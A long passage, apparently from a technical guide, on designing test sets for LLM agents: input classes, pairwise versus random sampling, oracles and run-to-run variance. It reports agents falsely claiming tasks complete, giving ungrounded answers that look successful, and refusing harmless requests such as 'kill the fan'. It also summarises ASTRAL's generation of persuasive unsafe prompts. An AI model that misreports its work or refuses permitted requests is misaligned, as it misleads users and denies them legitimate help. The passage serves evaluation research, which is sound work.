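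Testing with one, two, five and ten tasks avoids this. It also shows how performance declines as tasks are added, which comparing one task with two cannot do. For a model like o3, whose performance on the keyword test dropped soon after 150 words, tests at 10 and 100 words would have found almost no failures.

The largest number of tasks tested should be close to the largest number that users send in one request. Harada and colleagues fitted a simple statistical curve to results for up to five instructions and used it to predict performance with ten, but the prediction was wrong by 15 percentage points on average. When they used results for up to nine instructions, the error fell to 3 points.

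The easiest way to build the scale is to write a request with ten tasks and remove some of them to make the shorter versions. Each task then appears at several levels, so differences in task difficulty are less likely to distort the comparison. The order of the tasks should also vary, because position can affect whether a model follows an instruction. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models' tendency to neglect later instructions was strongest with around 150 to 200 instructions, although Vasileva found almost no effect of position with twelve or fewer.

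A long list of tasks also needs a reliable oracle. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to requests with five instructions, it accepted 82 percent of them, while a program that checked each rule accepted 57 percent. With ten instructions, the figures were 66 and 21 percent. A tester relying on GPT-4o's judgments would therefore have greatly underestimated the decline in performance. Checking each task separately, against the records where possible, should reduce this problem.

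### What is missing from a partial request

What the agent should do about a partial request depends on where the missing information is and what a wrong guess would cost.

- **The agent can look it up.** A sender asks for a laptop repair without the asset number, and the agent has a tool that lists the sender's only laptop. It should use the tool, since a question would waste the sender's time.
- **Only the sender knows.** The message does not say when the sender is free. The agent should ask, or propose a time that the sender can easily change.
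- **The agent must not guess.** The message asks for a new password for "Meyer", and the company has two people of that name. If the sender does not reply to a question, the agent should do nothing.

These groups are more specific than TAI3's single category for underspecified requests, and they matter more than the number of missing details. An agent may be able to safely use default values for three missing preferences, but not for a missing account name, even if that is the only detail missing.

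Agents sometimes guess even when they could look something up. In one *EVIDENT* task, a user who had worked in finance and had no technical background wanted a beginners' data analytics course on Coursera. The agent recommended a suitable course in detail without searching the site or opening the course page, so it never checked that the course was for beginners.

In 37 percent of the *EVIDENT* tasks that depended on such unstated needs, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an answer that seemed successful without seeing the required evidence. Telling an agent not to rely on its own knowledge did not fix this. With that instruction, the grounded success rate of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56 to 49 percent on the English tasks.

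### How often real commands are ambiguous

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how four blind or low-vision people used a web agent for a week. The participants gave it 576 commands that it should have been able to carry out. The agent reported completing 484 of them but had actually completed only 189.

Of the 295 false reports, 107 concerned underspecified commands, such as a request for a flight with no date or for the "best chocolate" with no explanation of "best". In another 75, several options fitted the command and the agent picked one without asking. For example, when a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, several flavors had the same lowest price. These two groups made up 19 and 13 percent of the 576 commands.

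The true shares may be higher, because the researchers looked for ambiguity only in tasks that the agent had wrongly reported as complete. The figures also don't measure how often the agent fails on ambiguous commands, because they include only failures. Four people are too few to represent users in general.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that checks at each step whether it needs a decision from the user. They compared it with other agents on 128 tasks that required asking the user a question and 128 that did not. To pass, an agent had to stop at exactly the right step on the first kind of task and finish without stopping on the second. The table gives the failure rates.

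| Agent | Question needed | No question needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed to pause when a choice was unclear | 82.0% | 66.9% |
| OpenAI Operator | 49.2% | 44.5% |
| Morae | 34.4% | 55.2% |

The effect of missing information depends on the agent. The instructed GPT-4o agent failed 15 percentage points more often on tasks where it needed to ask for information, while Morae failed 21 points less often on such tasks, partly because it also interrupted tasks that were already clear.

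Whether Morae or Operator fails less often overall depends on how common ambiguous commands are. When half the commands are ambiguous, Morae fails on 44.8 percent of tasks and Operator on 46.9 percent. In the field study, 32 percent of commands were ambiguous. At that share, Morae would fail on 48.6 percent and Operator on 46.0 percent. Morae fails less often only if more than about 42 percent of commands are ambiguous. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and both agents are from 2025, but the calculation shows why a tester should report failure rates for ambiguous and unambiguous commands separately.

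Testing equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests may not find many more failures than random sampling from usage. For Operator, 100 tests split equally between the two kinds would find 46.9 failures on average, while 100 random commands with the field study's mix would find 46.0. The stronger reason to separate the two kinds is that they need different oracles.

### Information that arrives in pieces

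Users often supply missing details later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does as well when it receives information gradually as when it receives everything at once. They divided complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and a simulated user revealed at most one more piece per turn.

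The 15 models succeeded about 90 percent of the time when they received the whole instruction at once and 65 percent when they received it in pieces. The paper's abstract gives a larger relative drop, 39 percent on average. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations, so two classes, instructions given all at once and instructions given in pieces, may be enough to test for this effect.

The models tended to assume the missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then keep it when new information contradicted it. A support agent could make the same mistake by booking a repair for tomorrow and keeping the booking after the sender adds that they are away until Thursday.

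The study probably understates the problem for the models it tested. The simulated user always supplied all the information eventually, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct. In real use, if a support agent booked the wrong repair before the right one, the wrong booking would still matter. On the other hand, the researchers did not tell the models that more information was coming, which a company can easily do in its agent's instructions.

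Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly and compared the best runs with the worst. When instructions arrived in pieces, the best runs were only slightly worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between best and worst grew considerably. A single successful run is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when a request arrives in pieces, so a tester should repeat such requests more often.

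All these models are from 2025 or earlier. *SEQUOR*, a 2026 study that Kutomanov summarizes, tested whether models keep to a user's conditions over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11 percent with one condition and by more than 38 percent with several. This suggests that long conversations still cause failures, although keeping to conditions is a different problem from filling in missing details.

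Laban and colleagues also sent all the pieces together in one message, as a list. A tester can do the same to separate the effect of gradual delivery from that of wording. If the support agent handles the original request and the list but fails when the pieces arrive one at a time, gradual delivery is the cause. If it also fails on the list, something probably went wrong when the tester divided the request.

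### Different oracles for complete and partial requests

The tester needs to decide the right behavior for each class before running the tests. An oracle that checks only whether the agent finished the task would reward guessing, and one that checks only whether the agent asked a question would reward asking every time.

| What the request lacks | What the agent should do | What the oracle checks |
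|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Carry it out without unnecessary questions | The final records, and that the agent did not ask for information it already had |
| Something the agent can look up | Look it up, then carry out the request | The final records, and that the lookup came before the change |
| Something only the sender knows | Ask, then carry out the request | That the question covers the missing detail, and that the final records match the reply |
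| Something it must not guess, and the sender does not reply | Stop | That no record changed |

Checking the order of events catches lucky guesses. If an agent guesses which of two people named Meyer needs a password reset, it will be right about half the time, and the final records will then look correct. On the English tasks in *EVIDENT*, the Gemini agent appeared to succeed 87 percent of the time, but only 56 percent of its answers were both successful and fully grounded in what it had seen.

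Such checks can also be too strict. An agent in *EVIDENT* used a site's search box and correctly found that there were no storm warnings for Oklahoma City. A person and one model judge accepted the answer, but two other model judges rejected it because the agent had not opened the city's own page of alerts. The oracle should specify what information the agent needs, but not how to get it. Morae's test similarly failed an agent for asking a sensible question one step early.

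For classes where the agent should ask a question, the test has to continue after it asks. A scripted reply is enough when the tester knows what the agent will ask for. Otherwise, a model can play the user, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues. They inspected several hundred simulated conversations by hand and found simulation errors in fewer than 5 percent, and errors that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2 percent. The reply should contain only the missing detail, because extra information would make the rest of the test easier.

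## Combining the divisions, and how the combinations compare with random sampling

The support agent's three divisions have two values each, so they give eight classes, and a tester can easily test every one. Finer divisions soon make that impractical. A tester might distinguish three wordings (direct, indirect and formal), four numbers of tasks (1, 2, 5 and 10), four kinds of context according to what is missing, and two ways of supplying the details (all at once or over several messages). That gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 96 classes, and every further two-valued division doubles the number. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, calculated that eight divisions with five values each would give more than 390,000 combinations, and that testing them all at five seconds per test would take over 20 days.

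The tester then has to choose which combinations to run. One method makes sure that values from different divisions appear together at least once. Another draws combinations at random, and in most of the experiments on language models it finds about as many failures as the first.

### Four tests instead of eight

A test set has t-way coverage if, for any t divisions, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Testers call 2-way coverage pairwise. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give the example of a program that must run on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of values. The support agent also has three divisions with two values each, so four of its eight requests can cover every pair.

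| Wording | Tasks | Context | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Single | Complete | Reset the Active Directory password for account jmeyer. |
| Technical | Compound | Partial | Reset the password for account jmeyer and schedule a repair for SSD read errors. |
| Conversational | Single | Partial | Morning! I can't get in, can you give me a new password? |
| Conversational | Compound | Complete | I've forgotten my password (I'm jmeyer) and my laptop keeps freezing. It says LT-4471 on the sticker. Could someone look at it Tuesday at ten? |

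Every pair of values occurs in exactly one row, but no row is conversational, compound and partial at once. A sender might write, "I've forgotten my password, I'm jmeyer, and my laptop keeps freezing too. Could someone take a look?" The agent resets the password but never asks which laptop is freezing. It may make this mistake only when a message has all three values, in which case all four tests in the table pass. Technical wording would make the repair stand out as a separate request, a single task would leave no second task to overlook, and complete context would leave nothing to ask.

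The four classes missing from the table also cover every pair, and they include the class that fails. These two sets are the only sets of four that cover every pair, so a tester who suspects a particular class should use the set that contains it. A tester who suspects no particular class has an even chance of picking the set that includes the failing one.

When a pairwise test with three values fails, the cause may be one value, two together or all three. The tester can identify the cause by changing one value at a time, which takes three more tests.

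For the 96 classes, covering every pair of values from different divisions takes at least 16 tests, and covering every group of three takes at least 48. Both minimums are achievable. Two of the divisions have four values each, so they form 16 pairs, and each test can contain only one of those pairs. The proportion of combinations that can be skipped grows quickly with the number of divisions. Kuhn and colleagues show 13 tests that cover every group of three values in ten two-valued divisions, which have 1,024 combinations.

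The same idea works for order. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* describes a method that systematically reorders the options in multiple-choice questions. The method revealed many inconsistencies in GPT-3.5 Turbo with relatively few tests. For a support request with ten tasks, listing the tasks in one order and then in reverse is enough to test every pair in both orders.

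### Pairwise tests against random draws

Pairwise tests have a smaller advantage than these savings suggest, because random draws from the same combinations also cover most pairs. The table shows how likely four pairwise tests and four independent random draws from the eight classes are to find a failure that always occurs when certain values are combined. For failures that depend on three values, the pairwise figure assumes the tester picks one of the two pairwise sets at random.

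| Values the failure needs | Share of classes that fail | Four pairwise tests | Four random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, such as partial context | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Two, such as compound and partial | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Three | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Pairwise testing helps most with failures that need exactly two values, because it guarantees that at least one test combines them. This advantage nearly disappears if the agent fails on that pair only some of the time. If compound requests with partial context fail in 30 percent of runs, the single pairwise test of that pair finds a failure with probability 0.30, and four random draws do so with probability 0.27. Both methods test the pair once on average, so they find the same average number of failures.

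Random draws also do well on larger problems. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 180 tests can cover every pair of settings in a system with 20 controls of ten settings each. The same number of random draws would contain any particular pair with probability 1 − 0.99^180 = 0.84. Similarly, 13 random draws from ten two-valued divisions would contain any particular group of three values with probability 0.82. These figures agree with *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing*, which reported differences of only 10 to 30 percent when the combinations covered were the same size as the combination needed to cause a failure.

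### How many values a failure needs

To choose t, a tester has to guess how many values must occur together to make the agent fail. For ordinary software, testers usually rely on a series of studies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered about 40 percent of failures, one or two values triggered about 70 percent, and up to three triggered almost 90 percent. A medical device failed only when four conditions held together, including a charged battery and 31 elapsed days. None of the failures they examined needed more than six values.

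NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, and calls the result "effectively exhaustive". But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that, in software that controls trains, pairwise tests detected only 52 percent of deliberately inserted faults on average, 3-way tests 57 percent and 4-way tests 60 percent. Part of the reason may be that such software also depends on timing and on its current state, which a list of input values leaves out. An agent likewise depends on the earlier conversation and on the records its tools use.

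Kuhn and colleagues also report a trial in ten commercial projects. Testers using pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as those who chose tests by hand, and 13 percent more defects in total. This is good evidence against choosing tests by hand, though one of the researchers runs a company that sells a pairwise testing tool. The trial did not compare pairwise tests with random ones.

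There seems to be no similar count for agents, but some of their failures depend on more than one condition. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate web pages, giving some a screenshot and a text description of the page and others only the screenshot. The gap between the two groups was much wider on cluttered pages, so a tester who varied only the clutter or only the type of input would have missed part of the problem.

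### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations make no sense. Suppose a tester of the support agent divides requests by what they ask for (a password reset, a repair or both), by what is missing (nothing, the account name or the repair time), and by wording (technical or conversational). That gives 18 combinations. A request for a password reset alone can't lack a repair time, because it doesn't need one, and a request for a repair alone can't lack an account name. Each rule removes two combinations, one for each wording, which leaves 14.

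The remaining combinations contain seven possible pairs of task and missing detail, and seven tests cover all pairs if the tester alternates the wording. Applying such constraints while building the set is safer than deleting impossible tests afterwards, because a deleted test might have been the only one that combined a conversational style with a password reset. Tools such as ACTS and PICT build t-way test sets automatically.

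Constraints can also make random sampling choose some valid combinations more often than others. Sorokin and colleagues first choose a combination and then remove the values that don't fit, such as a type of cuisine in a request for a museum. With 14 cuisine values, 14 different draws become the same museum request, so that request is 14 times as likely as the matching request for an Italian restaurant.

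A combination may be possible and still test less than it appears to. *WebMAC* uses PICT to combine classes of form fields and then adjusts the expected result. If the first name is "Tom@", the form should reject the entry whatever the surname is, so the test shows little about how the form handles the surname. Similarly, if the support agent asks for a missing account name and the test stops there, it doesn't show how the agent would have handled the repair in the same message.

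### How STELLAR builds and searches combinations

A group that includes researchers at BMW made the most direct comparison between t-way coverage and random sampling for systems built on language models. One of the systems they tested recommends places to drivers. They described each request to it by its style, its content and any errors in it.

| Group | Divisions |
|---|---|
| Style | Politeness, slang, indirectness, and tone from commanding to empathic |
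| Content | Type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, payment method and parking |
| Errors | Missing words, fillers such as "uh", and words replaced by others that sound alike |

GPT-4o-mini turns each combination into a request of up to 12 words. A polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". Two experts reviewed 50 generated requests and judged 93.5 percent of them valid on average, so a few tests probably did not belong to their intended class.

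STELLAR then searches for combinations that cause failures. It starts by running 20 random combinations and scoring the responses. It then makes new combinations from the existing ones, favoring those whose responses scored worst. It can swap values between two combinations, so that an Italian restaurant and a German bar become a German restaurant and an Italian bar. It can also change individual values at random. Repeating these steps moves the search toward combinations that fail often. STELLAR discards requests that are nearly identical to earlier ones.

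This process tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. The same researchers therefore developed a more varied search, STELLAR-D, in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). STELLAR-D keeps an archive of failing requests and rewards new requests that differ from them. It also regularly replaces some of the weakest combinations with new random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one least like the archived requests.

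### Failures found in two hours

The second study covered five systems: language models answering unsafe prompts, an open navigation assistant, BMW's navigation assistant, an open car-control assistant and BMW's car-control assistant. The car-control assistants are closest to the agents discussed here, because they carry out requests by changing settings such as windows, lights and heating. Testing the systems with different language models gave 18 configurations. Each method ran six times on each configuration, and each run lasted two hours and included about 900 tests.

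GPT-4o is the only model the researchers used with all five systems. The table gives its average number of failures per run on four of them.

| System | 4-way coverage | Random combinations | Guided search (STELLAR) | Varied search (STELLAR-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 79.0 | 77.0 | 216.2 | 96.3 |
| Open navigation | 22.0 | 21.8 | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| BMW navigation | 96.7 | 103.0 | 152.1 | 120.8 |
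| Open car control | 61.0 | 19.0 | 81.6 | 48.7 |

On the first three systems, 4-way coverage and random sampling found nearly the same number of failures. On open car control, 4-way coverage found more than three times as many as random sampling. But on BMW's car-control system, also with GPT-4o, random sampling found 281 failures, more than 4-way coverage's 232 and slightly fewer than STELLAR-D's 293.

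The results were similar for other models. On open car control, 4-way coverage found between 1.6 and 3.2 times as many failures as random sampling, depending on the model. In the 15 configurations of the other four systems, it found between 17 percent fewer and 28 percent more.

Close results are expected if a 4-way set contains every value about equally often, because it then tests the failing combinations about as often as random draws do. The difference on open car control is harder to explain, and the paper gives no reason for it. One possibility is that the runs ended before covering every combination of four values. The navigation system, for example, has 14 cuisines, 7 types of venue, 5 payment options and 5 ratings, counting "none" as a value where it applies. Full 4-way coverage would need at least 14 × 7 × 5 × 5 = 2,450 tests before constraints, far more than the 900 or so in a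 typical run.

If a run stops early, the order of the tests matters. The first tests in an automatically generated set may share many values, so the run will find many failures if those values cause them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often use ordered sequences when they can run only part of a set. Shuffling the tests would be an easy way to check whether order explains the car-control result.

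Unlike the other two methods, guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. This lets it shift tests toward classes with high failure rates, as Chan and colleagues recommended for ordinary programs, without knowing those classes in advance. In the January study, Sorokin and colleagues found that STELLAR revealed 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines on average. A higher share of STELLAR's tests also failed, so its lead did not come only from running more tests.

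### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Fixing one cause may remove dozens of failures at once, so a method that finds 20 failures of ten kinds can be more useful than one that finds 60 of the same kind. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods and used a program to cluster similar ones. They counted the clusters in which each method had found at least one failure.

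The table gives the results for open car control, where 4-way coverage had found so many more failures.

| Model | Failures, 4-way | Failures, random | Clusters reached, 4-way | Clusters reached, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.5 | 15.7 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 19.0 | 21% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 65.5 | 40.0 | 36% | 67% |

On average, 4-way coverage reached 28 percent of the clusters and random sampling reached 54 percent. This fits the idea that the 4-way runs kept testing similar combinations. On the other systems, the two methods reached similar shares. On open navigation, for example, 4-way coverage reached 85 percent and random sampling reached 82 percent.

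However, these percentages do not show how many kinds of failure each method found in total. To avoid penalizing methods that found few failures, the researchers compared equal-sized samples of failures, limited to the number found by the method with the fewest. With GPT-4o, they would have compared about 19 of the 61 failures from 4-way coverage with all 19 from random sampling.

Suppose, for example, that one method finds 60 failures of 11 kinds: 50 of one kind and one of each of the other ten. Another method finds 20 failures of ten kinds. A sample of 20 failures from the first method would contain only 4.3 kinds on average, so that method would appear much less varied even though it found one more kind in total. The car-control percentages therefore show that 4-way coverage produced more repetitive failures, but they don't show that a tester who examined all of those failures would have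 learned about fewer problems.

Comparing samples of different sizes creates the opposite problem, because a method that finds more failures has more chances to reach each cluster. The January study did not equalize the samples. On open navigation with GPT-5-Chat, STELLAR reached 96 percent of the clusters and random sampling reached 87 percent. In the second study, with equal samples and GPT-5, STELLAR reached 81 percent and random sampling reached 88 percent. The models and run times also differed, but equalizing the samples probably explains at least part of the reversal. Ideally, a study would report both the variety in equal samples and the total number of kinds of failure found.

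With equal samples, STELLAR reached 72 percent of the clusters on average across the five systems, while random sampling and STELLAR-DS each reached 78 percent. STELLAR-DS also found more failures than random sampling in most configurations, so it may be the better choice for a tester who wants both more failures and broad coverage of the clusters.

Clusters are only a rough guide to causes, since a program forms them from similarities in text. For BMW's car-control system with GPT-5, an expert reviewed 20 tests from each cluster and merged related clusters into six types of failure. The most common was ignoring part of a request, especially when the driver asked for several changes or the request contained errors. In another, the assistant refused harmless requests such as "kill the fan". That failure seems to occur only when a request combines slang with an order to switch something off,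 so a tester who varied only one of them could miss it.

### What the random baseline leaves untested

The random sampling in these studies drew from combinations of the classes, not from real usage, so it relied on someone's decision that slang, politeness, cuisine and payment method mattered. The experiments therefore compare ways of combining classes. They do not show whether testers find more failures with classes than without them.

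The difference could be large. If one of three politeness values is "rude" and the tester draws them with equal chances, about a third of the requests are rude. Real drivers probably ask for Italian food more often than Vietnamese, and most may never mention how they want to pay. The researchers looked at real conversations when choosing the style divisions, but did not use the frequencies of those styles to choose tests. As the formulas for one test per class showed, running equal numbers of tests per class can find many more failures than sampling from usage, or fewer, depending on where the system is weak.

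The comparison also gave every method equal time rather than an equal number of tests. This is reasonable for a company with one evening to test a system, but it favors a method whose requests happen to run faster. Response times from online models varied with the time of day, and Sorokin and colleagues repeated runs that were much slower than expected. Failures per 100 tests would be easier to compare with other studies.

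The oracle can also make errors. GPT-4o-mini judged the text of the responses, and the researchers measured its agreement with human judgments or existing labels by F1. A judge gets a high F1 score only if most of the failures it reports are real and it misses few real ones, and a perfect judge scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 on unsafe prompts, 0.71 on navigation and 0.96 on car control. For navigation and car control, a program also checked the recommended places or the final settings.

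Mistakes by the judge should affect random sampling and 4-way coverage about equally. Guided search is more vulnerable because it moves toward inputs whose answers the judge rates as poor, even when that rating is wrong. Part of STELLAR's lead on navigation could therefore come from false failures.

Some of the recorded failures are minor, too. The navigation judge scored relevance, directness and whether the assistant offered a next step, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and any weighted score below 0.75 was a failure. A fully relevant but slightly wordy answer with no next step would score 0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70 and fail. It would count as much in the failure totals as an answer that recommended a completely unsuitable place.

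The generated requests cause similar problems. In one car-control test, the request included "drop the temperature 25 degrees, will you?", and the assistant replied, "Want me to set the cabin to 25°C?" The expert classed this question as unnecessary, but the request could mean either "to 25 degrees" or "by 25 degrees", so asking seems sensible. Under the rules for partial requests, this test should arguably have passed.

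### Balanced coverage of safety categories

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination instead of a selection, to measure how often language models answer unsafe prompts that they should refuse. It combined 14 safety categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques into 420 classes, and used a model to write three prompts for each, giving 1,260 tests.

ASTRAL's baseline was a set of 1,260 prompts drawn at random from a fixed dataset, 90 from each safety category. ASTRAL's best version found more failures than this baseline in all seven models: 22 percent more for Llama 3, 31 percent more for Vicuna, and more than twice as many for each of the other five. The most successful version overall, which also searched recent news, found 1,126 failures in 8,820 tests.

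The safety categories cannot explain this advantage, because the baseline was balanced across the same 14 categories. The styles and persuasion techniques may have helped, but the examples that the researchers gave the generating model may have helped too. Those examples had all been selected because they had already led a model to answer unsafely, while the baseline prompts had not. The comparison also used only one run per version and model.

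ASTRAL lost most of its advantage when Sorokin and colleagues compared it with random draws from their own larger set of combinations. With GPT-4o, ASTRAL found 73 failures in two hours and random sampling found 77. With GPT-OSS-120B, ASTRAL found more, 35 to 21. But in samples of equal size, ASTRAL reached only 48 percent of the clusters on average, compared with 65 percent for random sampling. Balanced coverage can produce a narrow set of tests if it leaves out divisions that matter, such as typing errors deliberately combined with other styles.

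ASTRAL's results also suggest which divisions to keep. Writing style clearly affected the number of failures, but no persuasion technique stood out across the models. Dropping the persuasion division would reduce the 420 classes to 84, so the tester could run 15 prompts in each class with the same total number of prompts. The tester should first check whether persuasion matters in combination with a particular style, since similar averages can hide such an effect.

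### No direct test of the three divisions

No published study appears to have crossed wording, number of tasks and context for an agent and compared the results with those from requests drawn from real usage. The car-control experiment comes closest. It varied the style of requests and asked for changes to as many as three parts of the car at once, but it did not systematically compare complete requests with partial ones. It also drew its random baseline from the combinations rather than from real usage.

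A direct comparison of the two methods would need a log of real requests and an agent that has not changed since the tester designed the classes. The tester would run equal numbers of requests from each of the eight classes, and the same total number drawn at random from the log. The same oracle should judge both sets, without information about which set a request came from. The results should include both the number of failures and the number of different causes, because either method could find more failures but fewer causes.

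Comparing the two methods would require fairly large test sets. If 15 percent of the class-based requests and 10 percent of the requests from the log fail, the tester needs about 680 requests per method for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference. With 240 requests per method, which allows 30 per class in the class-based set, a real difference of this size would usually not be statistically significant.

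Testers can start by sorting the logged requests into the eight classes before running them. They can then use the failure rate in each class to estimate how many failures they would have found with equal numbers per class, without running a second set of tests. Rare classes would still need extra requests, since a class that makes up 1 percent of the log would supply only about seven of the 680.

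## Whether one input can stand for its class

Testing one request per class is enough only if the agent would handle the other requests in that class in much the same way. A single result can mislead, so the tester needs to try other members of the class in case the chosen request is unlike them, and to rerun the chosen request in case it passed or failed by luck.

### Variation between inputs and between runs

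A support agent that fails 20 percent of the time on a class of requests can do so in different ways. Each request might fail in one run out of five, or a fifth of the requests might fail every time and the rest never. In the first case, any request can stand for the class, but a single run reveals little. In the second, a single run shows exactly how the agent handles that request but almost nothing about the others.

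Two variances measure the difference. If input i fails with probability pᵢ, the variance between inputs, σ_b², is the variance of pᵢ across the class. The variance between runs, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. They add up to θ(1 − θ), where θ is the failure rate of the class. For both versions of the agent, the total is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. All of it is variance between runs if every request fails with probability 0.2, and variance between inputs if a fifth of requests always fail and the rest never do.

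A class that is homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense has neither kind of variation. The weaker assumption that every member is equally likely to fail requires only that σ_b² is zero.

### How often repeated runs disagree

Agents often succeed on an input in one run and fail on it in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each setup. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it would solve 52.9 percent of them at least once but only 15.5 percent every time, so 37 percent of tasks would give mixed results. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the figure was 27 percent. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

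Other experiments found more agreement. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, 82.5 percent of 280 combinations of model and task had the same verdict in all five runs. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports unanimous results in 81 to 97 percent of cases. Task difficulty explains part of the difference, because results vary little when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Scores on a single task can also vary widely even when overall agreement is high. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on a business software task in one run and 0.10 in another.

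The problem persists in newer models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. It reports low consistency in all of them and only small gains in overall reliability over two years. Its consistency scale is severe, though. A task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

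Some of the variation is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 tasks ten times each. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The values they passed to the tools agreed less, at 0.69, but these differences did not predict failure, since many were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capital letters. Differences in the choice or order of tools did predict failure, with agents succeeding in 90 percent of runs where the sequence of tools was stable and 61 percent where it was not. A tester should therefore not count a differently worded search as a disagreement.

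Ambiguous requests varied most. Their values agreed at 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified requests. A class of requests with partial context therefore probably needs more runs than one with complete context.

### How much members of a class differ

Rabanser and colleagues also measured the effect of rewording. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. Only some models performed well on the reworded tasks, and the newest did modestly better.

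However, their measure can miss disagreement within a class. It divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals and caps the result at 1. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 original tasks. If it fails ten of those after rewording but passes ten that it had failed, the measure is still 1, even though the result changed on 20 tasks. The measure is a sensible test of whether rewording hurts on average, but a tester has to compare results task by task to find out whether one wording can stand for another.

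A model can also behave very differently when the same problem is reworded. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the share of runs in which Qwen2.5 72B called a tool differed by 99 percentage points between wordings of the same graph problems. Nearly all of this difference came from one clause about the answer's format. When every wording ended in the same sentence instead, the difference disappeared. The same change reduced the difference from 69 points to 9 for Llama 8B, but hardly affected it for Phi-4 (34 points to 31) and increased it for Qwen3 8B (10 points to 21).

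*Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents that had to decide for themselves what to do. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated in 60 percent of runs with the original prompt that it needed an instruction. The rate was zero with one rewording of the prompt and 100 percent with another. Such open-ended prompts leave the agent far more freedom than a password reset does, so they are close to a worst case for using one input to represent its class.

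Inputs in the same class can also have effects that go in the same direction but differ in size. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* tested four wordings of an instruction to consider several approaches. All four made every model reason more, but the increase ranged from 3.0 to 6.7 times. Testing only one wording would have revealed the effect but not how much its size varied.

Two requests in the same class usually differ in content as well as wording, since they concern different people, laptops and dates. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured variation between questions with different content. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The variance between runs in the table is derived from the other published figures.

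| GAIA level | Model | Failure rate | Variance between questions | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 77.3% | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 37.7% | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 76.8% | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 45.8% | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 93.4% | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 55.8% | 0.160 | 0.094 |

In five of the six rows, results varied more between questions than between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues summarize each row by the share of the variance that lies between questions, and treat a higher share as a sign of a more consistent agent. But a less consistent agent can have a higher share if its success depends more on the question. On the hardest level, GPT-5's share is 63 percent and GPT-4o's is 30, only because GPT-5's success depended so much on the question. Its variance between runs is about twice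 that of GPT-4o. A tester should therefore look at both variances.

The questions at one GAIA level were not meant to be equivalent, so the members of a carefully defined class should differ less than those questions do. How much less depends on the class, so the tester has to measure it.

### More inputs or more repeats

An input that fails in 20 percent of runs passes a single run 80 percent of the time and n runs in a row with probability 0.8^n. That probability first falls below 5 percent at n = 14, so a tester needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure. An input that fails half the time needs 5 runs, one that fails in 10 percent of runs needs 29, and one that fails in 1 percent needs 299.

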